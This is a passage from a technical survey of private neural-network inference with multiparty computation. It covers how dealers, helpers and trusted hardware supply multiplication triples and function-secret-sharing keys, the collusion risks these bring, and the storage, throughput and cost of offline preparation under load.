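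Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, estimated the traffic for a whole model. Their system runs a Mamba model, which reads text through a running state instead of attention and so handles long documents better. The system computes the large linear steps under HE and the activation functions on secret shares. With 12 layers and 128 tokens, the activation functions use 27.9 million triples. A dealer would send 0.92 gigabytes to supply these, compared with an estimated 8.4 gigabytes using OT. Both amounts grow in proportion to the length of the text, reaching 14.7 and 134 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens.

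These figures are calculated from the number of bytes sent per triple, and the dealer could send less than they suggest. Zhu and colleagues count all six shares at 44 bits each, or 33 bytes per triple. With seeds, the dealer would send 5.5 bytes per triple, about 150 megabytes in total. Their OT figure assumes 300 bytes per triple, roughly what Gilboa's method needs with silent OT. At the 212 bytes that Lu and colleagues measured for 64-bit triples, HE would need about 5.9 gigabytes of communication. The budget covers multiplications and selections but not the roughly 10 million comparisons that the model also makes, which need their own correlated randomness.

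The online phase works the same way whoever does the preparation. Kerschbaum, Blass and Akhavan Mahdavi (2022) showed this in *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection*, where the task is for two companies to find the entries their databases have in common. They ran one online protocol with preparation from HE, OT, secure hardware and a dealer. Their online phase was up to 3.5 times as fast as its competitors. With preparation included, the protocol was at most 1.5 times as fast, and that was with secure hardware doing the preparation.

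### Keys for comparisons

A dealer can also supply correlations that are hard for two parties to generate themselves. The most important example is a pair of function secret sharing (FSS) keys, like those that help expand seeds into arithmetic triples.

To prepare a comparison, the dealer draws a random mask *r*, splits the test "is *u* − *r* negative?" into two keys, and gives each server one key and a share of *r*. In the online phase, the servers open *u* = *x* + *r*, which looks random. Each server then evaluates its key on *u*, and the two results are shares of the answer. For example, if *x* is 5 and *r* is 200, the servers open 205. Neither key reveals the 200, but the two results together show that 205 − 200 isn't negative.

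This takes one round of messages, while a circuit of AND gates takes several. Orca, a system for training and running image models on GPUs, and SIGMA, which runs Transformers, use FSS keys from a dealer. Two servers could make these keys without a dealer, but for long numbers that takes much more work. The main practical objection to FSS is that the keys are large. Zhu and colleagues put SIGMA's time for BERT-base on 128 tokens at 7.8 minutes with the keys included, compared with 5.1 minutes for BumbleBee, which has no dealer.

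CrypTen, a machine-learning library from Meta, uses the simpler form, taking its multiplication triples from a third party. The survey of private Transformers by Li and colleagues lists two more systems that use an outside dealer and one in which the user acts as the dealer while several servers do the computing.

### What a dealer can learn from one server

In the same example, the dealer can recover both inputs with the help of one server. The servers multiplied 7 by 9 and opened *d* = 163 and *e* = 65, and the dealer knows that *a* = 100 and *b* = 200. If server 0 passes on the two opened numbers, the dealer computes 163 + 100 = 263, which is 7 modulo 256, and 65 + 200 = 265, which is 9. Server 1 could also pass them on, because both servers see the opened values.

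The same addition works on everything else the servers open. In a matrix product, it reveals the entire input and weight matrices. In an FSS comparison, the dealer instead subtracts *r* from *u*. Together, the dealer and one server can therefore read the client's data at every layer and copy the model.

If a server keeps its message logs and the dealer keeps its seeds, the two can combine them even years later. Seed compression makes this easier, because two 16-byte seeds are enough to regenerate every mask the dealer made from them. A promise to delete the seeds is hard to verify, because the dealer could keep an identical copy. Neither the client nor the other server can detect the collusion, because every message is exactly what an honest server would have sent.

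A dealer that can read the traffic between the servers can unmask the values they open without colluding with any server, so the servers have to encrypt their connection. Other eavesdroppers can't unmask these values.

How much this matters depends on who the computing parties are. Anyone who uses two outside servers already assumes that the servers won't collude. Adding a dealer raises the number of pairs that could collude to recover the data from one to three, because either server could also collude with the dealer. If each pair has a 1% chance of colluding, the total risk is up to 3%. Li and colleagues point out that replicated sharing among three servers carries the same risk, since any two of them can recover the data.

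A dealer weakens the guarantee much more when there are more servers. In Sen and colleagues' five-server design, all five servers would have to collude to break the guarantee. If a single dealer made the triples, the dealer and any one server could break it together, and each added server would be another party the dealer could collude with.

Adding a dealer changes the trust assumptions most when the client computes directly with the provider, because that arrangement didn't previously need to assume that anyone wouldn't collude. The client must now trust that the dealer won't help the provider read its input, and the provider must trust that the dealer won't help a client copy the weights. In practice the provider would probably choose and pay the dealer, which gives the client good reason to worry. Zhu and colleagues use this client-server arrangement, and their security proof excludes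 collusion.

The provider also can't leave its weights unmasked, as in DELPHI, without revealing them to the dealer, which would need them to prepare that kind of triple. Otherwise, it has to mask the weights with a full matrix triple.

### Triples that are wrong

A dealer can send bad triples even without colluding. If it sends server 1 the number 109 instead of 108, the servers get 64 for 7 times 9, and nothing in their exchange looks unusual.

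A wrong triple can also leak information. If the dealer corrupts a bit triple used to compute the sign of one value, the ReLU may turn a positive number into zero or let a negative one through. Whether this changes the final prediction depends on the client's input, so a dealer that hears about a complaint or sees the client repeat a request learns something about that input.

The sacrifice check from SPDZ solves the first problem if the servers are honest and choose the check's random number after the dealer has finished. It doubles the number of triples needed, which matters little if the dealer makes them with so little work. Modulo 2^64, the check needs extra bits, as SPDZ2k's tags do.

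If a server might cheat too, the parties need tags on their shares. A dealer can produce these easily because it picks the tag key *α* and can multiply by it in the clear. But a server that learns *α* from the dealer can change any value and forge a matching tag. The tags therefore detect cheating by a server acting alone and mistakes by the dealer, but not collusion between the two.

### Several dealers instead of one

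If no single dealer can be fully trusted, customers can buy triples from several, as in Beaver's original model, but they can't combine the triples by adding them. Suppose one dealer sells a triple for 3·5 = 15 and another sells one for 2·4 = 8. The factors sum to 5 and 9, whose product is 45, but the products sum to only 23. The missing 22 comes from the cross terms 3·4 and 2·5, each of which needs a number from each dealer. Adding a second dealer therefore brings back the original problem of multiplying secrets that belong to different parties.

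*FANNG-MPC* (Aaraj, Aly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trusted helper with a group of dealers who don't trust one another. FANNG is a software framework for private inference that stays secure against malicious parties even when most of them collude. Aaraj and colleagues argue that a trusted helper contradicts the main idea of this setting, that "the parties do not need to trust anyone". The dealers run an SPDZ-style protocol with HE and zero-knowledge proofs, so the masks stay secret as long as one dealer is honest. The client and the model owner can both have a say in choosing the dealers.

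The dealers must then transfer the triples to the two parties who will use them. Aaraj and colleagues do this with a version of seed compression. Each dealer holds one share of every number. The dealer expands a short key into a random mask, subtracts the mask from its share and sends the result to the model owner. When a client arrives, the dealer sends the client the key. The client expands the keys from all the dealers and adds up the masks to get its share.

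This suits a service with many users. The model owner is known in advance, so the dealers can send it most of the data before anyone knows which client will use the triples. The client downloads only one short key per dealer, which is quick even on a phone. But the model owner receives corrections for *a* and *b* as well as *c* from every dealer, plus the tags.

A corrupt dealer can still add an error by sending inconsistent values, but the tags reveal it in the online phase. Since the client and the model owner each hold half of the tag key, a client who colludes with the model owner learns the whole key. Clients who fear such collusion need their own keys, so in the extreme case the dealers have to use a different tag key for every client.

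The drawback is that the dealers now need a lot of computation. They have to multiply encrypted matrices by each other, which takes a ciphertext modulus of about 760 bits for 64×64 matrices of 128-bit numbers, compared with about 148 bits for BumbleBee's products. The total work is as heavy as in any malicious-secure protocol, but it moves from the client and the provider to machines that do nothing else. The designers are working on hardware to speed up matrix triples and expect dedicated dealer services to take over this part. The computing parties still make the garbled circuits and truncation masks themselves.

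Placing the dealers close together for a fast network also reduces their independence. Aaraj and colleagues tested a network delay of 0.3 milliseconds, which they consider suitable for a triples-as-a-service provider whose dealers share a data centre. Whoever runs the data centre may have physical access to every dealer's machine.

Wang, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference*, also split the dealer's job among several third parties. These parties make the triples jointly under HE, and decryption requires all of them, so no single one sees the secrets. Their protocol is also designed to continue when a server cheats. Every server keeps encrypted copies of the other servers' shares and a commitment to each, which lets it check later that a share is genuine. When a server sends a wrong value, the others report it to a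 third party that stays online. If the accusation is correct, the third party publishes that server's decryption key, and the others recover its share and continue without it.

The protocol works with up to *n* − 2 malicious servers out of *n*. If the third party exposed *n* − 1 servers, the last server could combine their shares with its own and recover the client's input. The protocol was slightly slower than SPDZ in tests on small models with linear layers and squaring instead of ReLU.

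However, the recovery feature would let the online third party and any one server decrypt everything if they colluded, because the third party holds the keys and each server holds the encrypted shares. Wang, Dani and colleagues assume that their third parties follow the protocol, and they suggest that a client could play the online role. That would protect the client's own data from such collusion, but not the provider's weights.

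### A trusted helper with untrusted servers

Another approach keeps one dealer and protects against malicious servers instead. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a semi-honest helper to prepare the masks and tags, and allows all but one of the computing parties to be malicious. Only the helper sends messages during preparation, so a malicious party cannot introduce errors at this stage.

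The helper also shortens the online phase. The system replaces ReLU with polynomials, and the helper supplies shares of *r*, *r*², *r*³ and so on for a random *r*. The parties open *x* + *r* once and compute their shares of the whole polynomial locally. This takes two rounds regardless of the degree. For a polynomial of degree 4, the helper sends 12 numbers in advance.

The helper releases the mask on the output only if the tags are valid, so either every party gets the result or none does. In SPDZ, a cheater can take the result and quit before the others get it. Because the helper releases the mask, it has to be available when the computation finishes, whereas an ordinary dealer can leave after the offline phase.

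The system ran 2.3 to 6.8 times as fast as MD-ML and MD-SONIC on a local network and 1.3 to 5.6 times as fast on a wide-area network. Both of those protocols also tolerate a malicious majority, but they don't use a helper. The system's accuracy was within 0.5% of the original ReLU models, but the provider has to retrain its model to achieve this. Some of the speed-up comes from the polynomials rather than the helper.

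The parties must still trust the helper as much as before. The helper knows every mask, and every party knows every masked value, so the helper and one malicious party could together read everything. Wang, Chang and colleagues assume that the helper doesn't collude with any party. They suggest that the inference provider could be the helper if it contributes no data. This would suit a cloud company that hosts other firms' models, but a provider that owns the model has its own secret input, so it can't be a neutral helper.

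### Secure hardware as the dealer

The dealer could be a program instead of an organisation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a chip whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A small program inside a TEE, also called an enclave, could make the triples and give each party only its own shares.

*Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, 2020) describes Otak, an early system of this kind that ran on two servers at Microsoft Azure and Amazon AWS. The enclaves made only the FSS keys for the activation functions, and only in the preparation step. The ordinary machines made the matrix triples with a separate cryptographic method. This left fewer bugs for an attacker to exploit by keeping the enclave code below 1,300 lines, about a fifteenth to a thirtieth of what comparable systems used.

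Nawaz and colleagues warn that the hardware can leak information through software bugs and power consumption, that attackers can tap the memory bus, and that a manufacturer or supplier could insert a back door. Their system, Otak, therefore gives each server enclaves from three vendors, which make the keys together so that breaking one vendor's product reveals nothing. They calculated that Otak's processor time and network traffic cost 5.4 to 385 times less than those of earlier two-server systems without trusted hardware. Otak's security still depends on the servers being semi-honest and on no more than one vendor's hardware failing.

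More recent systems use the enclaves to remove the communication that silent OT still needs. In *Silentflow* (2025), by Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues, the client and the server each have an enclave, and the two enclaves agree on a secret seed from which both can derive the same pseudorandom values without further messages. For the trees in silent OT, the sender's enclave releases the root seed, while the receiver's enclave releases only the seeds beside the path to the hidden leaf. A small programmable chip, rather than the ordinary processor, does the rest of the expansion.

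This made OT generation up to 39.5 times as fast for weak devices such as wearables, which have to work in small batches because they have little memory. ResNet-50 inference ran 4.6 times as fast as with CrypTFlow2 and 4 times as fast as with Cheetah.

Keeping client data and model parameters out of the enclave isn't enough to protect them if an attacker breaks it, although the designers say it is. In the collusion example, the dealer never saw 7 or 9 either. The receiver's enclave holds the root seeds and the offset Δ, which are enough to compute every string the sender has. A receiver that extracted them could read both messages in each OT instead of one. A sender that broke into its own enclave would learn the bits that the receiver's choices come from, except in a few positions that the errors hide.

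A broken enclave is therefore equivalent to a dealer who colludes with the owner of the machine. Collusion with an outside dealer requires the dealer's cooperation, but an enclave is on the premises of the party that would benefit from its secrets. That party can attack it for as long as it likes without anyone's help.

*TAMI-MPC* (Li, Totonchi Asl et al., 2026) extends the design from OT to entire comparisons. The usual protocol splits two numbers into chunks of a few bits, compares the chunks with OT, and combines the results with AND gates, one level at a time. The new design combines all the chunks at once. To multiply three shared bits in a single round, for example, the enclaves prepare shares of three random bits and of every product of two or three of them. The parties open the three masked bits and do the rest locally. Such products are difficult to prepare with OT but easy for a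 dealer, who knows the random bits.

For a 32-bit comparison in eight chunks, online traffic falls from 216 bits to 39 and the number of rounds from five to two. The gain is greatest on slow connections. With 100 megabits per second and a delay of 80 milliseconds, BERT-base took 380 seconds, compared with 2,828 for BumbleBee. On a fast local network, it took 272 seconds, compared with 701.

The 2026 design does more to limit the damage from a breach. The enclave discards the secret masks and choice bits after using them, and the designers acknowledge that an attacker could use a retained mask to recover model weights. Discarding these values protects past requests only if the enclave also destroys the seeds that produced them or irreversibly replaces those seeds. An attacker who breaks in before the preparation can still see the masks as the enclave makes them.

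### Who would be the dealer

The client is the most natural dealer for its own requests, because its inputs don't need to be hidden from it. It can draw the masks, multiply them, send each outside server a seed, and send the corrections to one of the servers. For BERT-base's weight products, the client would upload about 85 megabytes per request, which is reasonable on a broadband connection. If the model's weights are public, as in the drug-screening system of Pentyala and colleagues, this arrangement requires no additional trust.

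A client that supplies the triples knows the masks, which is a risk to the provider when the weights are private. The client and one server together could unmask the weights, and such a client is easy to plant. A malicious client could also send wrong triples. An error in *c* shifts a hidden value by an amount the client picks, so the client can test how the inner layers respond and may learn the weights faster than it could from normal requests. To prevent this, the servers would have to check every triple.

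A company that specialises in triples would have a reputation to protect and no interest in any particular client's data. But it would also hold the masks for many services, so anyone who stole its seeds would need logs from only one server per service to read that service's traffic. Government agencies are another risk, and Nawaz and colleagues count them among the possible attackers, along with rogue administrators and hackers. Azure and AWS both belong to US companies, so US courts could order both to hand over their data. Choosing a dealer or server in another country would make this harder.

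The dealers and helpers in the systems described above ran on machines the researchers controlled, so the experiments don't test whether independent companies would behave as promised. Real deployments of multiparty computation offer some guidance on choosing operators, though not on buying triples. In 2008, Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet in an auction that ran on secret-shared bids. One server belonged to Danisco, the company that bought the beets, one to the growers' association, and one to the research project that built the system. Danisco would have profited from seeing the bids at the growers' expense, so the two had little reason to pool their shares. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two servers in the United States added up statistics from exposure-notification apps without seeing any one phone's data. The nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service ran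 one and the National Cancer Institute ran the other.

Google and Mastercard avoid the problem by computing directly with each other on data they own. As Kerschbaum and colleagues note, they use private set intersection to link ad clicks to purchases.

A private-inference service could apply the same principle by letting clients help choose the dealer. A hospital association, for instance, could run the dealer for its members, who would have to trust only an organisation that answers to them. The provider would want assurance that the association won't help a member copy the model. A contract can require each side to delete seeds and logs, and it can provide for audits and penalties. Such a contract works best against careless operators, because an audit can find a log that should have been deleted, but it does much less against deliberate collusion, which may go undetected.

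## Whether preparation stays offline when requests keep arriving

Every request uses up triples, whether they come from HE, OT, short seeds or a dealer. MPC protocols usually make them in an offline phase, before the request arrives. Sun and Makri describe this split into offline and online phases as the most common way to design MPC protocols. De Viti and colleagues recommend using idle periods for the offline phase and leave a closer study of online and offline costs to future work. If idle periods are long enough to make all the triples, a client cares only about the online time, which is all that many papers report.

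Critics object that a busy service has few idle periods for preparation. Garimella, Jha and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Cryptonite* that papers on private inference timed one request at a time and left open who pays for the preparation. With the protocols they tested, preparation stayed offline only when requests arrived about once every 17 minutes. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) add in *Beyond Latency* that a provider can sometimes hide the waiting time for preparation, but never its energy use or monetary cost.

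In Pentyala and colleagues' tests of their drug-screening system, the two servers took about 5 seconds to score a batch of 512 molecules, and the dealer took 78 seconds to prepare the material for that batch. A dealer working around the clock would prepare enough material for about 567,000 molecules a day, which the servers could use up in just over an hour and a half. Keeping the servers busy would take about 15 such dealers.

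The servers also have to load the material into memory before the online timing starts. Its keys take up more than 10 megabytes per molecule on each server, or about 5 gigabytes per batch. A disk that reads one gigabyte per second would need about 5 seconds to load them, as long as the scoring takes.

### How long a stock lasts

If preparing one request takes 30 minutes and three requests arrive every hour, the service prepares material for two requests an hour and uses material for three. Its stock shrinks by one request's material an hour, so a stock for ten requests lasts ten hours and a stock for 100 lasts about four days. After that, the queue grows by one request every hour. More storage delays the queue but doesn't raise the long-run limit of two requests an hour. The limit is lower if the same machines also answer the requests.

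A stock is more useful when demand follows a daily pattern. A hospital service open eight hours a day might prepare its weight products with HE, which takes a 64-core machine about 58 seconds per request in Lu and colleagues' measurements. Without a stock, the machine can support 62 requests an hour. If it also works through the other 16 hours, it prepares material for 993 more requests, and the service can answer 186 an hour while it is open. At BERT's 170 megabytes per request, that stock takes up about 170 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. This is the strongest case for using idle hours, though the comparisons also need OT.

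Whether preparation can stay offline also depends on who the parties are. Two outside servers can keep one stock of triples and use it for any client. When the client computes directly with the provider, the triples work only for the client who helped make them. The provider then has to guess which clients will return, and each client needs to be online during quiet hours to help prepare them.

Random arrivals cause shortages even when preparation keeps up on average, because several requests may come close together. Let *ρ* be the average time to prepare triples for one request divided by the average gap between requests, and let *S* be the number of requests that a full stock can serve. In a standard queueing model, where arrivals and preparation times vary randomly and the service refills its stock one request at a time, a fraction *ρ*^*S* of requests arrive when the stock is empty.

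| *ρ* | Requests that find a stock of 3 empty | Requests that find a stock of 10 empty | Stock needed to keep this at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6% | almost none | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 11% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 44 |
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 90 |

Steadier preparation times would reduce these shortages, but a provider would still need a large stock to use 90% of its preparation capacity. A provider that can store enough for only a few requests would still have to leave most of that capacity unused.

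### An image classifier under load

Garimella and colleagues were the first to study private inference under a stream of requests. Their 2023 paper models one client and one server running DELPHI, which uses HE for weight products and garbled circuits for ReLUs. Earlier papers had run both sides on server hardware, but Garimella and colleagues used a low-power Intel Atom board for the client and a 32-core AMD processor for the server, connected by a one-gigabit wireless link. They measured each step and put the timings into a simulator. Their main example is ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on small images from the TinyImageNet dataset.

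| Seconds per request | Garbled circuits | HE | Communication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 25 | 1,080 | 704 | 1,809 |
| Online | 200 | 0 | 42.5 | 243 |

The offline phase takes 88% of the total time. It also leaves 41 gigabytes of material on the client's device for each request, so even a client that sets aside 128 gigabytes can store material for only three requests.

The simulation sent requests at random moments for 24 hours and averaged the results of 50 runs. At very low request rates, clients waited only for the online phase. Offline work began to add to the average wait when the rate reached one request every two hours, and requests began to queue at one every 70 minutes. At one every 30 minutes, each client waited for both phases of its own request and for the requests ahead of it.

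Trouble began at one request every two hours, even though the offline phase takes only half an hour, because randomly timed requests sometimes bunch together. With a stock of three, the formula above gives the share of requests that arrive when nothing is prepared as about 2% for two-hour gaps and 8% for 70-minute gaps. These are probably overestimates because the simulated preparation took a steady amount of time. With 30-minute gaps, *ρ* reaches 1 and no stock is large enough.

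Most of the 41 gigabytes consists of garbled circuits, which take 18.2 kilobytes per ReLU on the client. Newer protocols avoid garbled circuits, and by the counts given earlier, the triples for a 64-bit ReLU take about 72 bytes per party, roughly 250 times less. The same network would then need around 160 megabytes for its ReLUs. The storage problem in this study therefore mainly affects systems of DELPHI's generation, but preparation speed limits any system.

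Garimella and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the client prepares the garbled circuits and the server evaluates them. The server then stores most of the data, and the client's share falls from 41 gigabytes to 8. The online phase also becomes about twice as fast, because the server evaluates the circuits in 11 seconds, while the Atom board took 200. But the Atom board then needs over six minutes per request to prepare the circuits, and uses about 1.8 times as much energy on them.

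Running the layers in parallel cut the homomorphic encryption (HE) time for ResNet-18 from 17.8 minutes to 2.4. This and a better division of the wireless link between uploads and downloads made requests 1.8 times as fast on average and let the service sustain up to 2.24 times as many.

Faster hardware would leave communication as the main bottleneck. Garimella and colleagues estimated the effect of future devices that made garbled circuits 100 times as fast and HE 1,000 times as fast. The HE speedup reduced the total time only from 645 seconds to 492, because most of the remaining time was spent on communication. A network with ten times the bandwidth cut the total to 54 seconds, and a model with a tenth of the ReLUs cut it to 6. Only 1.6 of those 6 seconds were online, so preparation would still take most of the time.

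### Small devices run out sooner

Systems that replace garbled circuits with silent OT can run out of OTs within a single request. Cheetah keeps a pool of up to ten million OTs per generator. When a comparison empties the pool, the computation stops until the generator refills it. Totonchi Asl and colleagues counted these stops in October 2026 while Cheetah ran ResNet-50 on an x86 machine and a ZCU102, a small board with modest processor cores and a programmable chip.

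| | x86 machine | ZCU102 board |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the OT pool | 1,440 MB | 119 MB |
| Refills during one request | 56 | 2,269 |
| Share of comparison time spent on refills | 17.5% | 43% |
| Share of the whole run spent on refills | 4.0% | 21.7% |
| Time for the whole run | 380 seconds | 455 seconds |

The refills took about 15 seconds on the x86 machine and 99 on the board. That 84-second difference is larger than the 75 seconds by which the board was slower overall, so refills seem to explain why the board fell behind. Preparing every OT beforehand would have saved only 4% of the wait on the x86 machine but over a fifth on the board. However, the client uses about 515 million OTs per request, which take up 8 gigabytes when stored in raw form at 16 bytes each, and weaker devices have the least room for them.

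Totonchi Asl and colleagues therefore abandoned the large stock of OTs and triples. In their design, the programmable chip prepares them for the next batch of comparisons while the processor runs the current one. ResNet-50 ran up to 1.26 times as fast, close to the 1.28 times that removing the refills entirely would have achieved. A version that sped up the generator but still returned full pools to memory ran slower than ordinary software.

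Overlapping preparation with online work can hide all of the preparation time only if the online work takes at least as long. In a test of 200,704 separate multiplications, the baseline spent 99.6% of its time making 32-bit triples with Gilboa's method, which left almost no online work to overlap with. The new design was still 1.39 times as fast as the baseline, probably because its hardware made the triples faster. It was 2.24 times as fast for comparison operations, which have a longer online phase.

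### When the stock consists of function keys

Systems that use FSS keys for comparisons have the fastest online phases and the largest stocks of precomputed material. Huang and colleagues tested how much of that speed remains when preparation is counted. They compared optimised versions of two kinds of protocol on the same machines, each with a Xeon processor and an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. CrypTen converts shares into bits and uses triples throughout, while Orca and SIGMA use triples for multiplication and FSS keys for comparisons. The study also covered fully homomorphic encryption, which has no offline phase of this kind.

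They ran both parties on one machine and calculated the network time from the measured rounds and bytes. The table gives their results for BERT-base with 128 tokens, in requests per second, when the servers process 128 requests together.

| Network | Triples, online only | Triples, with preparation | FSS keys, online only | FSS keys, with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s, 0.02 ms delay | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
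| 50 GB/s, 0.02 ms delay | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| 70 MB/s, 70 ms delay | 0.02 | 0.017 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| 1 GB/s, 70 ms delay | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.042 |
| 50 GB/s, 70 ms delay | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

On every network, FSS is about two to three and a half times as fast online. With preparation included, it is 1.6 to almost 6 times slower. A comparison of online time alone would therefore favor FSS, even though it would be slower for a provider running at full load.

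The ranking is different for a single request on a slow connection. With a 70-millisecond delay and one gigabyte per second, BERT-base took 34 seconds online with FSS keys and 186 with triples, because triples need many more rounds of messages. Including preparation, the times were 55 and 187 seconds. FSS therefore suits a service that gets occasional urgent requests and has time to prepare more keys between them.

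Preparing triples probably takes little time in these results because a dealer supplies them, as is usual in CrypTen. Two parties generating the same triples with homomorphic encryption (HE) or oblivious transfer (OT) would take far longer.

Huang and colleagues also simulated a service that classifies small images with ResNet-20 over the slowest network. Its 200 jobs of 128 images each need 3.8 terabytes of keys, or about 150 megabytes per image. The servers can process about 6 images per second while keys last, but only 0.4 once they run out, which is roughly the rate at which a 70-megabyte-per-second link can deliver new keys. A terabyte of keys would last about 19 minutes at full speed and take four hours to replace.

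With too little storage, some jobs waited more than 300 seconds, but that figure is only illustrative. A new job arrived every 10 seconds on average, and each took 21 seconds online at 6 images per second, so a queue should have built up even with unlimited keys.

The amount of storage varies widely with the model and the method. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, put the one-time material for a request with FSS at 17.1 gigabytes for BERT-base and 256 gigabytes for LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. The table compares these figures with those for other systems.

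| Prepared material for one request | Size | Requests per terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, FSS (Xue and colleagues) | 256 GB | 3 |
| ResNet-18, garbled circuits on the client (Garimella and colleagues) | 41 GB | 24 |
| BERT-base, FSS (Xue and colleagues) | 17.1 GB | 58 |
| BERT-base weight products, matrix triples, each server | 850 MB | 1,176 |
| ResNet-20, FSS (Huang and colleagues) | 150 MB | 6,700 |
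| Drug-screening model, FSS, each server (Pentyala and colleagues) | over 10 MB | under 100,000 |

Large stocks of triples must also be read from disk fast enough for the online phase. Huang and colleagues calculated that a disk reading one gigabyte per second would add 47% to BERT-base's online time for a single request and reduce the online throughput of large batches to 12% of its normal level. Several drives with a combined speed of about ten gigabytes per second would remove the delay.

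*FuseFSS* (2026), a system for BERT and GPT models, generates keys that are 20% to 24% smaller than SIGMA's in 14% to 23% less time. BERT-base still needs well over 10 gigabytes of keys per request.

Secure hardware could remove the need to stockpile keys. Xue and colleagues build on an accelerator that sits beside the graphics processor's cache and makes each key just before using it. They report that this accelerator reduces the offline traffic for BERT-base from 17.1 gigabytes to 0.1 and the total time on a local network from 18.8 seconds to 1.42. Their own design adds protection against malicious servers. They estimate that, with this protection, using an outside dealer to supply the keys would require 37.6 gigabytes per request and take 43.9 seconds in total, including 37.6 seconds to distribute the keys. Their hardware would take 3.83 seconds. The estimates come from a performance model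 rather than a finished chip, and both parties have to trust the hardware as they would a dealer.

### What each request costs

Clients don't wait for offline work, but the provider still pays for it. Huang and colleagues estimated costs from Amazon's prices, which they put at about $0.001 per second for a machine with one graphics card and $0.02 per gigabyte of traffic on a fast dedicated link. At those prices, sending the 17.1 gigabytes of keys for one BERT-base request costs 34 cents. The online computation takes two machines a little over a second each when they process large batches, which costs less than half a cent. LLaMA2-7B's keys would cost about $5 per request.

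Traffic is billed by the byte, so sending the keys at night or over a faster link saves no money. Huang and colleagues found that data transfer accounts for most of the cost of FSS and that triples are often cheaper. Servers in the same building could exchange data for less, but then one company might control both. Huang and colleagues consider that arrangement less realistic for parties who must not collude.

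Moving the work to a dealer doesn't necessarily make it cheaper. Lu and colleagues' BERT-base run, which has no dealer and no offline phase, used two 64-core machines for 2.55 minutes and sent 6.4 gigabytes. If those machines rent for about the same price per second, the run costs around 43 cents, which is close to the FSS figure, but the client waits two and a half minutes instead of a few seconds. For BERT-base, the dealer and the FSS keys seem to shorten the wait rather than lower the price, although this comparison is rough because it combines measurements from different systems.

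Cost is less of an obstacle for small models. At the same prices, preparation for the drug-screening model costs about $55 per 100,000 molecules, around 14 times the online phase's cost of about $4. The combined $59 is unlikely to stop a drug company from screening 100,000 candidates.

Energy follows a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues estimate that the triple-based system used the least, and that network activity during preparation accounted for most of the energy FSS used. They approximated these figures by multiplying typical power draws by the time spent in each phase. Their charts exclude the energy used by the wide-area network, since the provider doesn't pay for it directly. At the 850 joules per gigabyte they cite, carrying the keys for one BERT-base request takes about 14,500 joules, roughly what a 250-watt graphics card uses in a minute.

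### What makes a request cheaper

Batching, or processing many requests together, saves the most in the online phase. All requests in a batch share the same rounds of messages, which spreads the network delay across them. On the fastest wide-area network, Huang and colleagues found that increasing the batch from one BERT-base request to 128 raised the throughput of the triple-based system 51-fold. The FSS system, which has fewer rounds to share, gained 25-fold online but only 6.4-fold with preparation included.

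Batching does nothing for the bytes, because each request needs its own masks and keys. Pentyala and colleagues show how quickly this limit takes over:

| Molecules per batch | Online time per molecule | Communication | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 67.8 ms | 10.6 ms | 56.9 ms |
| 64 | 20.9 ms | 8.9 ms | 12.0 ms |
| 256 | 11.5 ms | 8.6 ms | 3.0 ms |
| 1,024 | 9.5 ms | 8.6 ms | 0.9 ms |

For large batches, nearly all the remaining time is spent sending half a megabyte per molecule from each server. Larger batches don't reduce the dealer's time per molecule, which was 152 milliseconds for a batch of 512 and 172 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024.

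A batch also has to fill up before the computation starts. At one request per second, the first client in a batch of 128 waits about two minutes. Drug screening avoids this wait because one company submits thousands of molecules at once. Outside servers can combine requests from different clients, but a provider that computes directly with each client can only batch requests from the same client.

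Urgent requests are hard to fit into such a system. *Almost-Free Queue Jumping for Prior Inputs in Private Neural Inference* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers a local hospital that is sending a queue of scans to a central hospital's model when an emergency patient arrives. Adding the new scan to the next batch delays everyone behind it. The paper's system, PrivQJ, arranges the encrypted data so that the computation for each waiting scan also produces a piece of the urgent scan's result. A batch of the right size produces all the pieces, so the urgent scan needs no extra HE operations. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the added overhead more than tenfold. PrivQJ works for convolutional image networks, assumes semi-honest parties, and requires the urgent input to come from the same client as the queue.

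Idle machines are the other main source of savings. Huang and colleagues found that servers running the smaller models over wide-area networks wasted up to nearly half of their energy while waiting for messages. Servers could use that time to prepare triples for later requests, especially with HE, which needs a lot of computing and little traffic. Preparation can also run at night on machines the provider already pays for, which adds electricity and traffic costs but requires no extra hardware. A service that is busy around the clock has no spare machines and must buy or rent enough capacity for both phases.

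Running all the HE layers in parallel shortens the preparation of each request but does not reduce the total work, so it helps only if processor cores would otherwise be idle. Garimella and colleagues compared it with giving each core a separate request to prepare. When the client had 16 gigabytes of storage, enough for one request, the average wait was 936 seconds with parallel layers and 3,013 with separate requests. When the client had 140 gigabytes, enough for 17 requests, the service finished a preparation every 627 seconds with separate requests and every 939 with parallel layers. Parallel layers were slower in that case because the layers differ in size, so the cores with small layers finish early and wait for the largest one.

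## Whether one preparation can serve many requests

A provider answers every request with the same weights, so the servers can reuse the part of each matrix triple that protects the weights. In the two-server system of Nawaz and colleagues, the model owner uploads shares of the weights once per model, the servers transform and store them, and only the correlated randomness has to be new for each inference.

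Sen and colleagues went further with CryptGNN, in which the servers make one set of triples for each client and derive the triples for all of that client's later requests from it. The predictions are correct, but each server can work out relations between the client's private inputs.

### Keeping the mask on the weights

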